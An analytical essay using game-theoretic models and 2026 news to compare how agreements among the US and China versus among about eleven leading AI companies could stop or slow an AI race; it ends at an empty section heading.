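# Stopping an AI Race: Agreement Among a Few States or Among Many Companies

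## Two ways to stop an AI race: agreement among companies and agreement among states

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable AI first. Competitors are under pressure to spend less time on safety, because testing a system and learning to control it take months that a rival can use to get ahead. People who fear the outcome have suggested two ways to stop or slow the race. The companies could agree among themselves, or the states behind them could agree and make their companies comply. Both ideas have some history. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The United States and China have since agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

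Early writing on AI races mostly described rival laboratories. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, summarised in the EA Forum's entry on AI races, any number of teams compete to build AI first. Later writing more often describes races between nations. According to the same entry, a race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely.

### Why a competitor who fears the race may still not stop

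Two competitors, A and B, must each choose whether to stop or to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assign numerical payoffs to this choice for two states that might build superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. The table uses their numbers, except that *x* stands for what a competitor gains by racing while the other has stopped. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

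| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 10, 10 | 0, *x* |
| **A races** | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both competitors would rather stop together than race together, since 10 beats 1. Whether they manage it depends on *x*.

Suppose *x* is 12. A then does better by racing whether B stops (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and each ends with 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither side can rely on the other's promise to stop unless something outside the game backs it.

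Now suppose *x* is 2, the value that Katzke and Futerman choose. If B stops, A should stop as well, because it gets 10 by stopping and 2 by racing. A should race only if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both stop and one where both race, and each side would stop if it were sure that the other would.

How sure A must be that B will stop depends on the payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that an AI company should cooperate if the expected value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth *xp* + (1 − *p*), where *x* is A's payoff from racing while B stops. A should therefore stop when *p* is greater than 1/(11 − *x*). When *x* is 2, the chance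 that B stops only has to be above one in nine. When *x* is 9, the game is still an assurance game, but A must think B more likely than not to stop. When *x* is 10 or more, stopping is never worth more to A than racing, however confident A is that B will stop.

A competitor can fear the race and still take part in it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said something similar in a July 2026 petition. They wrote that competitive pressure was too intense for any one company to slow down alone, according to *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), which relayed a report by the American outlet Axios.

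Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. Katzke and Futerman argue for the assurance game, starting from an assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, a loss of control would threaten the state that built the system, and whoever commanded the system could overturn that state's constitution. Winning alone is then worth little, and *x* is low. The weak point in this argument is that states act on what they believe about these dangers. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it does not. If the state considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build the system.

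In two formal studies from 2026, the game that AI developers face depends on how likely a disaster is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-seeking firms that share the risk of a disaster whenever their capabilities outrun safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At middling risk, both racing and restraint can be equilibria, and at high risk, racing no longer is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn more in any single round than two safe ones (2 each against 1), so a single round poses no dilemma. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Always playing safe is therefore the better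 joint policy only if the accumulated risk exceeds about 13 per cent. People who disagree about the danger are likely to disagree about which game they are in.

Cooperation is easier to sustain when competitors interact repeatedly, because they can reward restraint and respond to a breach with one of their own. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that this can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt, but they add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. If one developer could use AI to build more capable successors faster than anyone could follow, its rivals might not get another round in which to retaliate.

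### Four questions to put to any agreement

An agreement to stop can fail in several places, and four questions find most of them:

1. How many parties must agree?
2. How much do they distrust each other?
3. Can they see whether the others comply?
4. Who can punish a breach?

The number of parties matters because a single racer may be enough to make everyone else's restraint useless. Suppose that each party keeps its word with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In a pact of two, A relies on one partner, who keeps its word with probability 0.9. In a pact of ten, A relies on nine partners, and the probability that they all keep their word is only 0.39. If *x* is 9, A needs better than even odds to stop, so it stops in the pact of two and races in the pact of ten, even though it trusts each partner equally in both.

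Distrust has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is doubt about whether the rival will keep its promise, which lowers *p*. The second is enmity, which is how much worse a competitor rates a rival's safe victory than its own. Enmity changes the payoffs by making it more painful to be left behind and more attractive to overtake. A competitor with enough enmity will race even if it is certain that its rival will keep its promise.

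Verification, the means of checking on one another, does not change the payoffs in the table. Katzke and Futerman explain that if each side can see the other start to race, it will race too, so a side that cheats cannot hope to enjoy *x* for long. If it can race in secret, it can again hope to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag between what a firm has built and what its rival can observe makes restraint harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Katzke and Futerman also describe a trade-off in inspection. Inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance but not so much that they expose a state's defences. Companies presumably face a similar trade-off, since they have trade secrets to protect.

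Punishment does change the payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with *x* at 12, if an enforcer fines whoever races 3, racing alone yields 9 and racing together yields −2. Stopping is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Enforcement is attractive because neither side needs to trust the other, but it requires an enforcer who can detect a breach and is able and willing to collect the fine.

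### Who is racing at the end of 2026

The number of parties to an agreement depends on whether one counts companies or governments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes models from five prominent American developers in its capability index: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI). It also includes models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* adds the Chinese technology giants ByteDance and Tencent, which makes eleven companies under two governments.

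The count of eleven depends on a judgement about which companies are at the front of the race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees three leading companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. On that view, an agreement among today's leading Chinese companies might not include next year's.

Most of the Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the models' parameters and run them. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how far the followers are behind the leaders. In late May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on its index, up from about three months in its October 2025 finding. The gap looks wider in some fields, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives six to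 seven months for cyber capabilities as of mid-October 2026.

These figures may understate how far the followers lag. According to *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though it notes that poor hosting of open models on private tests may exaggerate the difference. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That figure measures performance rather than time, and a small performance gap can still take months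 to close.

### Companies inside states

The eleven companies operate under the authority of the two governments, so the two groups are not separate alternatives. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would bind the governments, but it would reach OpenAI or DeepSeek only when each company's own government turned the terms into law or orders and enforced them. Although the treaty would have only two signatories, its success would still depend on the conduct of about ten firms.

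Governments partly decide how far they enter the race. The simulated races in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) followed three patterns: companies competed with each other, companies competed with state backing, or states competed directly. Races purely between companies arose especially when states gave companies broad freedom and ignored the risks.

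Competition between states also limits agreements among companies. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development on a single Saturday in September 2026, but all four ran American or American-owned laboratories. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that companies in democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects before those projects pull ahead.

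ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes how tight this limit is. It puts China six to seven months behind the United States, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones closely, through distillation and other means. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. If that is right, the United States could slow its own companies considerably without an agreement with China, and only one state would have to act. But the estimate concerns developers who have always had a leader to follow, and it is harder to know how they would do without one.

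### Two claims about states, and first doubts

The case for turning to states rests on the claims that fewer and more powerful actors agree more easily, and that states' enforcement powers make up for their distrust of each other.

The arithmetic of the ten-party pact supports the claim about numbers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also defend counting only two powers, because the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would need are extremely concentrated, even though the world has many powers. But in their model, when two states are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race, even if both admit that it will probably end in ruin. Two evenly matched enemies may therefore be worse placed to stop a race than a larger and more uneven group.

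This doubt does not by itself favour an agreement among companies. The American companies were closer rivals than the two countries were. On Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, the best models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within about three points of each other, while the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by eight. But the companies do not have the military stake that states do. A company that loses the race loses money and may cease to exist, whereas a state may believe that losing would leave it at the winner's mercy.

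A government can enforce an agreement by fining a company, inspecting it or closing its data centres, and no company can do that to a competitor. But a government has these powers only within its own borders. No court could collect the fine of 3 from the United States or China, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Each state could still punish the other by resuming the race or striking its data centres, but a strike risks the war that the agreement was partly meant to prevent. Even at home, the power to enforce is of no use to an agreement that the government does not want. In September 2026 the US government, the party best able to punish American companies for racing, was encouraging them to race. President Trump had rejected the companies' calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, as Homeland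 Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports.

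## What models of racing say about fewer and more hostile competitors

If fewer competitors agree more easily, two states should find it easier to stop an AI race than eleven companies. Formal models support this when the competitors are equally hostile to one another. When hostility also varies, the result can reverse, as it does in the earliest model of an AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety. The teams make no agreement, so the model shows how dangerous a race becomes when nobody stops it.

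### How numbers and enmity set the level of safety

Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

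A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The width *μ* determines how much skill matters. When *μ* is large, the teams' capabilities differ so much that cutting safety rarely changes the winner, but when *μ* is small, a slight cut can win the race.

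Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then face the same choice, and in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same *s*. To find it, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε* while the others stay where they are:

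- The team's chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, because the cut moves it up by *ε* on a scale of length *μ*.
- Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the better chance of winning is worth *εse*/*μ*.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

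A team gains by cutting safety as long as *se*/*μ* is greater than 1/*n*. The teams therefore cut safety until *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or not at all if *μ* is at least *ne*. This gives *s* = min(1, *μ*/(*ne*)), which agrees with the paper's result. The probability of a disaster is 1 − *s*.

The derivation also explains why extra teams are dangerous. A team's gain from cutting safety is the same for any *n*, but its loss shrinks as *n* grows, because a team that is unlikely to win loses little by making its own victory riskier. Enmity raises the gain. Only the product of enmity and *n* matters, so halving the number of teams does not reduce the danger if their enmity doubles.

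The following figures are illustrative arithmetic with *μ* = 1 and do not come from the paper.

| Competitors | *n* × *e* | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, *e* = 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two states, *e* = 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five companies, *e* = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two hostile states do worse than the five mild rivals but slightly better than the five moderately hostile ones. Two states are safer than five companies only if the states' enmity is less than two and a half times the companies'. Against eleven companies, the limit is five and a half times. The formula does not help estimate *e* for real competitors, and people who disagree about how much the United States and China fear each other's victory will disagree about which group is safer.

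Both states in the table would gain from an agreement. If both were completely safe, each could expect a payoff of 0.5, but in equilibrium each expects only 0.25. However, if one state is completely safe, the other does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. This is a mild prisoner's dilemma, because a penalty worth 0.05 would remove the incentive to cheat. With five companies and an enmity of 0.5, a company gains about 0.02 by cheating on full safety. In this model, a small punishment can therefore prevent a large loss, if someone can impose it.

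### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how safe it can be. If the lead is Δ and the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning is then worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 can be no safer than 0.2 if it wants to rule out being overtaken. Dario Amodei described the same constraint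 when he said that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

With *μ* = 1 again, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Competitors | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, *e* = 0.2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Two states, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five companies, *e* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

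When teams know how strong they are, the rows stay in the same order, but the five mild rivals lose much of their advantage. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own strength or everyone's depends on enmity and on *μ*.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and when every team knows every team's capability, unless *μ* is so large that all the teams are fully safe. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk. In that situation, with an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent if *μ* = 1, but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent if *μ* = 4. The chance falls when *μ* = 4 because only weak teams take risks, and a weak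 team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The danger of information in the model may apply less to verification, even though verification lets competitors see more of each other. The teams in the model have no agreement, so they can use information only to work out how much safety to give up. Parties to an agreement need to know whether a rival is complying, not how strong it is. In practice, though, an inspection may reveal both. An inspector who counts a rival's chips to confirm that it has stopped also learns how quickly it could start again.

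The model leaves out a good deal. Teams choose only once, so none can respond to a breach. The model also assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but American companies may mind losing to each other less than losing to a Chinese one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest unequal enmity as a refinement. It would matter here because a race among eleven companies under two governments has rivalries both within and between countries.

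### Restraint over many rounds

Economists who study cartels use a standard model of how long restraint can last when competitors meet repeatedly. Suppose *n* equal firms share a profit of 1 in each round, so each earns 1/*n*. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for one round, after which the others retaliate and no firm earns anything. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is lower if firms are impatient or if the next round may never happen.

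Keeping the agreement is worth 1/*n* + *δ*/*n* + *δ*²/*n* + … = 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) to each firm, and breaking it is worth 1. The firms therefore keep the agreement if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.91 for eleven. Firms in a larger group must be more patient because each firm's share is smaller while the reward for breaking the agreement stays the same.

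This result favours small groups and does not take hostility into account. But it assumes a later round in which the others can punish a cheat, which a race to self-improving AI might not offer. Suppose a round of cheating also brings a probability *w* of winning for good, and winning is worth *V*. Cheating is then worth 1 + *wV*, and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/(*n*(1 + *wV*)). If *w* is 0.2 and *V* is 10, two firms need a discount factor of 0.83 instead of 0.5, and five need 0.93 instead of 0.8. As *V* grows, the threshold approaches 1 for any number of firms. Two states that each expect a decisive military advantage from winning may therefore need a higher discount factor to cooperate than five companies that expect a temporary commercial lead.

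In one family of repeated AI race games, retaliation can come late. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two players develop AI over *W* rounds and collect small benefits on the way to a large final prize. Two safe players finish together and split the prize. An unsafe player who meets a safe one works *s* times as fast, finishes in *W*/*s* rounds and takes the whole prize. If neglecting safety doubles its speed, the unsafe player earns the prize at four times the rate of a player in a safe pair. The small benefits are easier to protect, because an unsafe player may lose its share of them in any round when someone discovers that it is neglecting safety.

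*To regulate or not* (2019) extends this game to many teams and includes a conditionally safe strategy. A team that follows it is safe in the first round and stays safe only if every other team was safe in the round before. Against a team that is always unsafe, it is safe for one round and unsafe in all the others, yet the payoff formula gives it no share of the final prize. In a group of many teams, a single unsafe member makes all the conditionally safe teams unsafe.

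Repeated dealings also might not sustain cooperation if competitors can foresee the last round. The political scientist Kenneth Oye discusses this familiar objection in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the start. Oye considers this unimportant in most international affairs because governments do not know when their dealings will end. But AI developers who believed that the next training run could produce a decisive system would have some idea of when theirs would end.

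### Why small groups find it easier to agree

The cartel threshold assumes that the parties have already agreed and can recognise a breach. Large groups have trouble with both. According to Oye, having more parties makes it harder to identify their common interests and negotiate terms that suit them all. He compares the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to cooperate to avoid war, with the summer of 1914, when it was much harder even to tell whose decisions mattered.

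A larger group is also more likely to include someone who cares little about the future or who cannot tell whether others are complying. Punishment is also harder to target in a larger group. When there are only two parties, retaliation hits the one who cheated. If twenty parties share an agreement and one breaks it, the others can retaliate only by breaking it too, which hurts those who complied and may end cooperation. An AI pause would have the same problem if the only punishment for racing was for everyone else to race.

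Oye also draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, in which members of a group prefer to let others provide something that benefits all of them. Group size matters because each member receives only a share of the benefit. Suppose one developer gives up 3 units of value by showing restraint, which reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 10 units to the whole group. In a group of two, the developer receives half of the benefit, or 5, and should show restraint even if its rival does not. In a group of five, it receives 2 and should leave the restraint to others. This example ignores whatever the developer loses by falling behind, which is the main drawback of restraint in a race.

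These are reasons to prefer two states to many companies, but a state is also made up of many actors. To retaliate in kind, a government must change policy when its rival does, but Oye notes that arms makers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own. A government that promised to restrain AI would face similar pressure from its AI companies.

Oye's remedies for large groups mostly involve building institutions. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO used a coordinating committee, CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. CoCom kept a list of prohibited goods, so each supplier knew what would count as a breach and the others had no need to retaliate over exports that were not on the list. AI companies could in principle write a similar list. The parties can also divide a large bargain into small steps, so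 that a cheat gains little at any one of them, or link it to other business. For example, a state that broke an AI agreement might lose a trade concession. These links are one way states can restore the later rounds that a winnable race takes away, and states have many of them with each other, while companies have few. But the loss of a trade concession is a poor deterrent if the winner expects to dominate everyone.

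### Relative gains between two rivals

Realists, who hold that states care above all about power and survival, have long argued that states refuse deals that would benefit them for fear that a rival will gain more. Enmity in an AI race is similar to this fear. In 1991 the political scientist Duncan Snidal modelled how much the fear of a rival's gains hinders cooperation, and found that it does so most when there are only two states.

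The stop-or-race game shows why. In its assurance version, each state receives 10 if both stop, while a state that races alone receives 2 and leaves its rival with nothing. Suppose a state gives weight *r* to the gap between its own payoff and its rival's, and weight 1 − *r* to its own payoff. Stopping together leaves no gap and is worth 10(1 − *r*), while racing alone is still worth 2. The state will therefore race against a rival that has stopped only if *r* is more than 0.8. If racing alone yields 9 instead, it will race once *r* exceeds 0.1. This matches Snidal's conclusion that relative gains matter much less when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. If both states care only about the gap, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so they have nothing to agree on.

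With more than two states, each must consider how it compares with all the others, not just with its partner in a deal. A state that rejects a profitable deal because its partner would gain slightly more may fall behind the states that accept such deals. Additional competitors can therefore make cooperation easier, although larger groups are usually thought to make it harder.

This argument fits trade better than a pause in AI development. Two countries that trade grow richer and gain on those that do not, but two developers that pause lose ground to any third that continues. Extra competitors therefore bring the usual problems of cooperating in a larger group, without much of the benefit that Snidal found. Snidal also allowed that relative gains can affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate, as they do in AI.

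In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Snidal and Robert Powell, Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Grieco also thought that Powell's model, though more constructive, overlooked other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. They disagreed about how strongly states care about these gains, which is as hard to measure as enmity.

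### A long future makes bargaining harder

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that patience can also make an agreement harder to reach. States must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are usually several that both would prefer to none. If they expect the agreement to last, small differences in its terms add up, so each has reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

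In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals that divide the benefits of cooperation differently. Each waits for the other to give in, and both bear the cost of having no agreement while they wait. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which any breach that comes to light ends cooperation for good. A state keeps the deal if

*rd* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)],

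where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, *d* is how long a breach stays hidden, *a* is what it earns by cheating, *c* is what it loses without cooperation, and *z* is what the deal gives it. Both states must meet this condition. Slow detection makes cheating more attractive, and so does a small share of the benefits.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state gains 1.5 a year by cheating and loses 1 a year without an agreement, and that there are two possible deals, each splitting a benefit of 1 a year 80 to 20 in favour of a different state. The state with the smaller share is more likely to cheat. If the states discount the future at 50 per cent a year, either deal will last as long as a breach cannot stay hidden for more than about 16 months. When the states hold out for the larger share, they take six months on average to agree. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the deal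 could survive a breach that stayed hidden for six and a half years, but the average standoff would last two and a half years.

The length of a standoff matters more in an AI race than in most trade talks, because the competitors keep building while they argue. They are also likely to disagree over the terms, since a freeze at today's level of capability suits the leader, while a common ceiling above everyone's present level gives followers time to catch up. Fearon's analysis also suggests that the government more afraid of the race may have to concede more to end it, because a state that suffers more from the lack of an agreement is in a weaker bargaining position.

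Fearon adds that states have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect any agreement to be unenforceable. Serious talks are therefore weak evidence that the parties think a deal could be enforced. If there are no serious talks, the parties may doubt that a deal could be enforced, or they may not want one.

His model includes only two states, which know each other's payoffs, and neither can win the contest outright. If one side could break the agreement and win permanently before the other noticed, the threat to end cooperation would come too late. Companies also have to bargain, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to be more generous. But a company that expects to be bankrupt or bought within five years has less reason to hold out for terms that would pay off in twenty.

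### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues, at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere, studied two states that decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In their preprint, which has not undergone peer review, each state's choice depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, between the leader (which they call the Frontrunner) and the follower (the Laggard);
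- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, when the loser suffers nothing, to 1, when the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against a safe victory worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. They drew on surveys of AI researchers to choose this figure, but warn that such surveys are highly uncertain.

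They describe four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states find it rational to pause, while in Preemption both race. Trust is the assurance game, where each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Two thresholds for *C* separate these worlds. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states behave alike, let *s* be the safety of a racing state (0.85), and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the boost from racing. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

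*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *q* − 1.

It will pause even if the rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *q* − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The resulting numbers do not appear in the preprint.

| Lead | Leader's chance if both behave alike | Both race | Between the two | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
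| None | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | *C* below 2.8 | Trust, 2.8 to 4.3 | *C* above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Subversion, 1.4 to 3.6 | *C* above 3.6 |

A mutual pause between two evenly matched states can hold only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For each state to pause regardless of what the other does, this ratio, *C*, must be almost nine. The formulas show that a small lead can make a pause harder to sustain than no lead, although Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with near-parity. At a lead of 0.1, the follower gains so much by racing against a pausing leader that both race unless *C* is at least 2.8.

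Lower stakes make a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 and the states are level, a mutual pause becomes possible at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty, *σ*, also lowers the threshold to about 0.8. The preprint describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always wins, so *σ* seems closer to a measure of how much luck decides the winner.

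These results are easier to compare with Armstrong's than their different terms suggest. Rescaling the payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe victory 1 makes enmity equal to *W*/(1 + *C*). A state that detests its rival can therefore have low enmity in Armstrong's sense if it fears losing control much more than losing the race. This means that persuading governments of the danger could reduce enmity as much as reconciling them would. For example, two states with an enmity of 1 regard a lost race as no better than a catastrophe. If both came to believe that a catastrophe was worse by 1.6 times the value of winning, their enmity would fall to 0.38, and they would choose complete safety in Armstrong's no-information model with *μ* = 1.

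Roussel and colleagues believe that governments already perceive the danger more clearly than before. They point to open letters by researchers, to polls (in one, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe), and to official measures such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This evidence is stronger for the public than for governments. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. According to a column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September 2026 and has also said "Whoever wins AI, wins", which in this model puts *W* at its maximum.

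Sinha places Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing in the world of Subversion, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while export controls hold China back. Sinha objects that the follower stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe, and that taking away its chips does not change its mind. The formulas support him on this point, since a longer lead makes the follower less willing to pause, but it also makes the follower less likely to win. If *C* is 2 and the leader pauses alone with a lead of 0.2, the follower wins 38 per cent of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 5.7 per cent. With a lead of 0.4, the risk falls to 1.1 per cent. Export controls could therefore reduce the risk without producing an agreement, if they did lengthen the lead.

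In this model, two states that both pause still compete, and one of them eventually wins safely, so a pause looks more like a slow, careful race than a ban. Each state also chooses only once, between two extremes. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and list others. The model gives each state a single will, although its leaders are also trying to win elections. It also ends the race at the first success, although the loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain, which supports the claim about the number of competitors, but they have not yet modelled this.

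### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman base their case for the assurance game on what it would take for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how bad losing control would be.

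A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's project early, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It might also try to steal the technology. If spying works, the leader cannot keep its lead, and if it fails, the rival has more reason to attack. A race would avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals were unaware of the stakes, the project stayed secret, or rivals thought they could win. Katzke and Futerman reply that there would be no reason to race against unaware rivals, that a project of this size would be hard to hide, and that a contest close enough to reassure the follower would leave no time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

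A sudden leap also makes control harder. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on far more capable ones, and there would be little time to invent others. The threat to the winner's own constitution would also grow, and an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend, because a race would force developers to work quickly, in secret and without public input.

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to contain a slip. It gives 2 to a state that stops alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make stopping better whatever the rival did. But they write that a state should race if its rival does. Swapping the two numbers gives the assurance game they describe.

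The paper's reasoning is hard to fault if leaders accept all of its premises and their consequences, but they may not. A government can believe that the winner takes everything and still dismiss the danger of losing control, as Trump's remarks suggest he does. The risk of war is harder to dismiss because it depends on what the rival believes. A president who thinks superintelligence is easy to control should still worry that China might attack before it exists. Of the dangers in the paper, a government that otherwise wants to win is most likely to take this one seriously.

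The need for trust would also make verification important. Katzke and Futerman draw on a study of dual-use technology by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which argues that inspection works best when outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use and the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control to fail for AI in general but to work for superintelligence, which would need unusually large data centres and which nobody yet depends on. They concede that training spread over many sites, or more efficient algorithms, would weaken this conclusion. Sinha adds that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

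Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about enforcement than many who want a treaty. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that states must be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the parties would rarely need such measures, because no rational state would want to race once it trusted the others to stop, and the prospect of war might be enough to enforce the agreement. But this prospect deters a state only if it expects its rivals to discover that it is racing in time to stop it.

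## How past agreements among companies and among states have fared

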